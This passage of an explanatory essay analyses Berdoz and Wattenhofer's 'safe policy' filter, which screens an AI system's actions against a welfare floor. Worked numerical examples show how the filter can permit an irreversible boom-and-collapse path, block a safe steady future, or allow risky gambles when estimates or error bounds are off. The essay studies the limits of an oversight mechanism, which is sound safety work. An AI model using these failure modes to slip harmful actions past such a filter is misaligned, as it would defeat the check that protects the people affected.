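They also acknowledge that their planner needs citizens who can observe and evaluate an entire state of society. No citizen could rate even a million states, so a model would have to predict most of the ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome, and applies this to real preferences, including those about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. A planner that made this assumption could estimate each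 person's weights from a limited number of questions and calculate the remaining ratings. But the guarantee would then also depend on how well the features capture what people care about.

### Safe policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that their planner could be the main tool for social decisions, because the accuracy of existing models limits the tolerance it can achieve. They propose using its calculations to screen the actions of another system, such as one built on a language model. For this purpose they define a *safe* policy. Given a welfare floor ω, a policy is safe if, in any current state and with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that it might take satisfies

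$$\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\sup_{\pi'}\mathcal W^{\pi'}(s')\Big]\ge\omega.$$

The left side is the discounted welfare that the best policy could still achieve after the next state, averaged over the possible next states. A state is destructive if no policy from there can reach ω. The filter blocks actions that fail the test and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to 1. (The paper's formula divides by the total probability of the blocked actions, but it should divide by the total for the permitted ones.) If every action fails, the system stops acting.

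We can test the definition on future A, in which welfare is 10 for five steps and 2 forever after. Let γ be 0.8 and ω be 25, which corresponds to a steady welfare of 5. Suppose that once the boom has begun, nobody can prevent the collapse. With m boom steps still to come, the remaining discounted welfare is (10 − 8γᵐ)/(1 − γ):

| Action | Boom steps still to come | Best welfare from there | Result |
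|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the first boom step | 4 | 33.6 | Passes |
| Enter the second | 3 | 29.5 | Passes |
| Enter the third | 2 | 24.4 | Fails |

Entering the boom passes the test even though it makes the collapse certain. The test first fails two steps later, when no alternative is left. The filter then stops the AI, but the collapse still happens. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that society is probably not yet in a destructive state when the system stops. That is true here, since the second boom step still has a value of 29.5, but every possible next state is destructive.

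The filter works better if society can leave the boom later. Suppose society can still switch to a steady welfare of 6 after the second boom step. The filter then blocks the third step and permits the switch, which has a value of 30. So the filter protects society from an irreversible mistake only if the consequences come soon enough to affect the discounted total.

A higher γ lets the filter respond to the collapse earlier, provided that the designer also raises ω. At γ = 0.95, a floor of 25 would be useless, because even a permanent welfare of 2 totals 40. The floor equivalent to a steady welfare of 5 is now ω = 100. Entering the boom allows a total of at most 69.7, so the filter blocks it at the outset. If ω is always set to the total for a steady welfare of 5, the filter blocks the boom at the outset for any γ above about 0.889.

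The price of a higher γ is a need for more accurate estimates. The filter cannot observe the best achievable welfare, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer have it permit an action only if the planner's estimate for that action is at least

$$\gamma\omega+U_{max}+\alpha.$$

U_max is the highest possible utility, used in place of the unknown welfare of the next state. The margin α allows for errors in the model, the simulations and the polls. If utility runs from 0 to 10, a model that misjudges a 50% chance by one percentage point adds 5 to α when γ = 0.8 and 80 when γ = 0.95.

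Using U_max can also make the filter permit the boom and block future B, which has a steady welfare of 6 and satisfies the definition of safety at every step. At γ = 0.8 and ω = 25, an action needs an estimate of at least 30 + α to pass. The true value is 36.9 for the boom and 30 for future B, so if the estimates are accurate, this happens whenever α is between 0 and 6.9. A designer could avoid the problem by subtracting the estimated welfare of the next state instead of adding U_max to the threshold.

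At γ = 0.95 and ω = 100, the threshold is 105 + α. This blocks the boom, whose value is 76.2, and permits the steady future, whose value is 120, only if α is below 15. Even with unlimited simulations and a poll of the whole population, the model must then estimate a 50% chance to within 0.19 percentage points.

Planning also still requires a lot of computation. At γ = 0.8, with two actions, a perfect model and a poll of everyone, a planner with H = 15, K = 1 million and C = 16 million has an α of about 2.9 for δ = 0.05 and simulates about 10¹¹¹ states per decision.

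The guarantee holds for a model of any accuracy, as long as the designer knows how large its error can be. A poor model makes α so large that the filter blocks every action. Underestimating the error is more dangerous, because the filter may then allow destructive actions.

Even with perfect estimates, a safe policy can risk reaching a destructive state, because the definition averages over the possible next states. At γ = 0.8, a coin toss between a permanent welfare of 10 and a permanent welfare of 1 has an average discounted total of 27.5, which is above the floor of 25. To rule out such gambles, a designer would have to limit the probability of reaching a destructive state as well as set a floor on the average achievable welfare.
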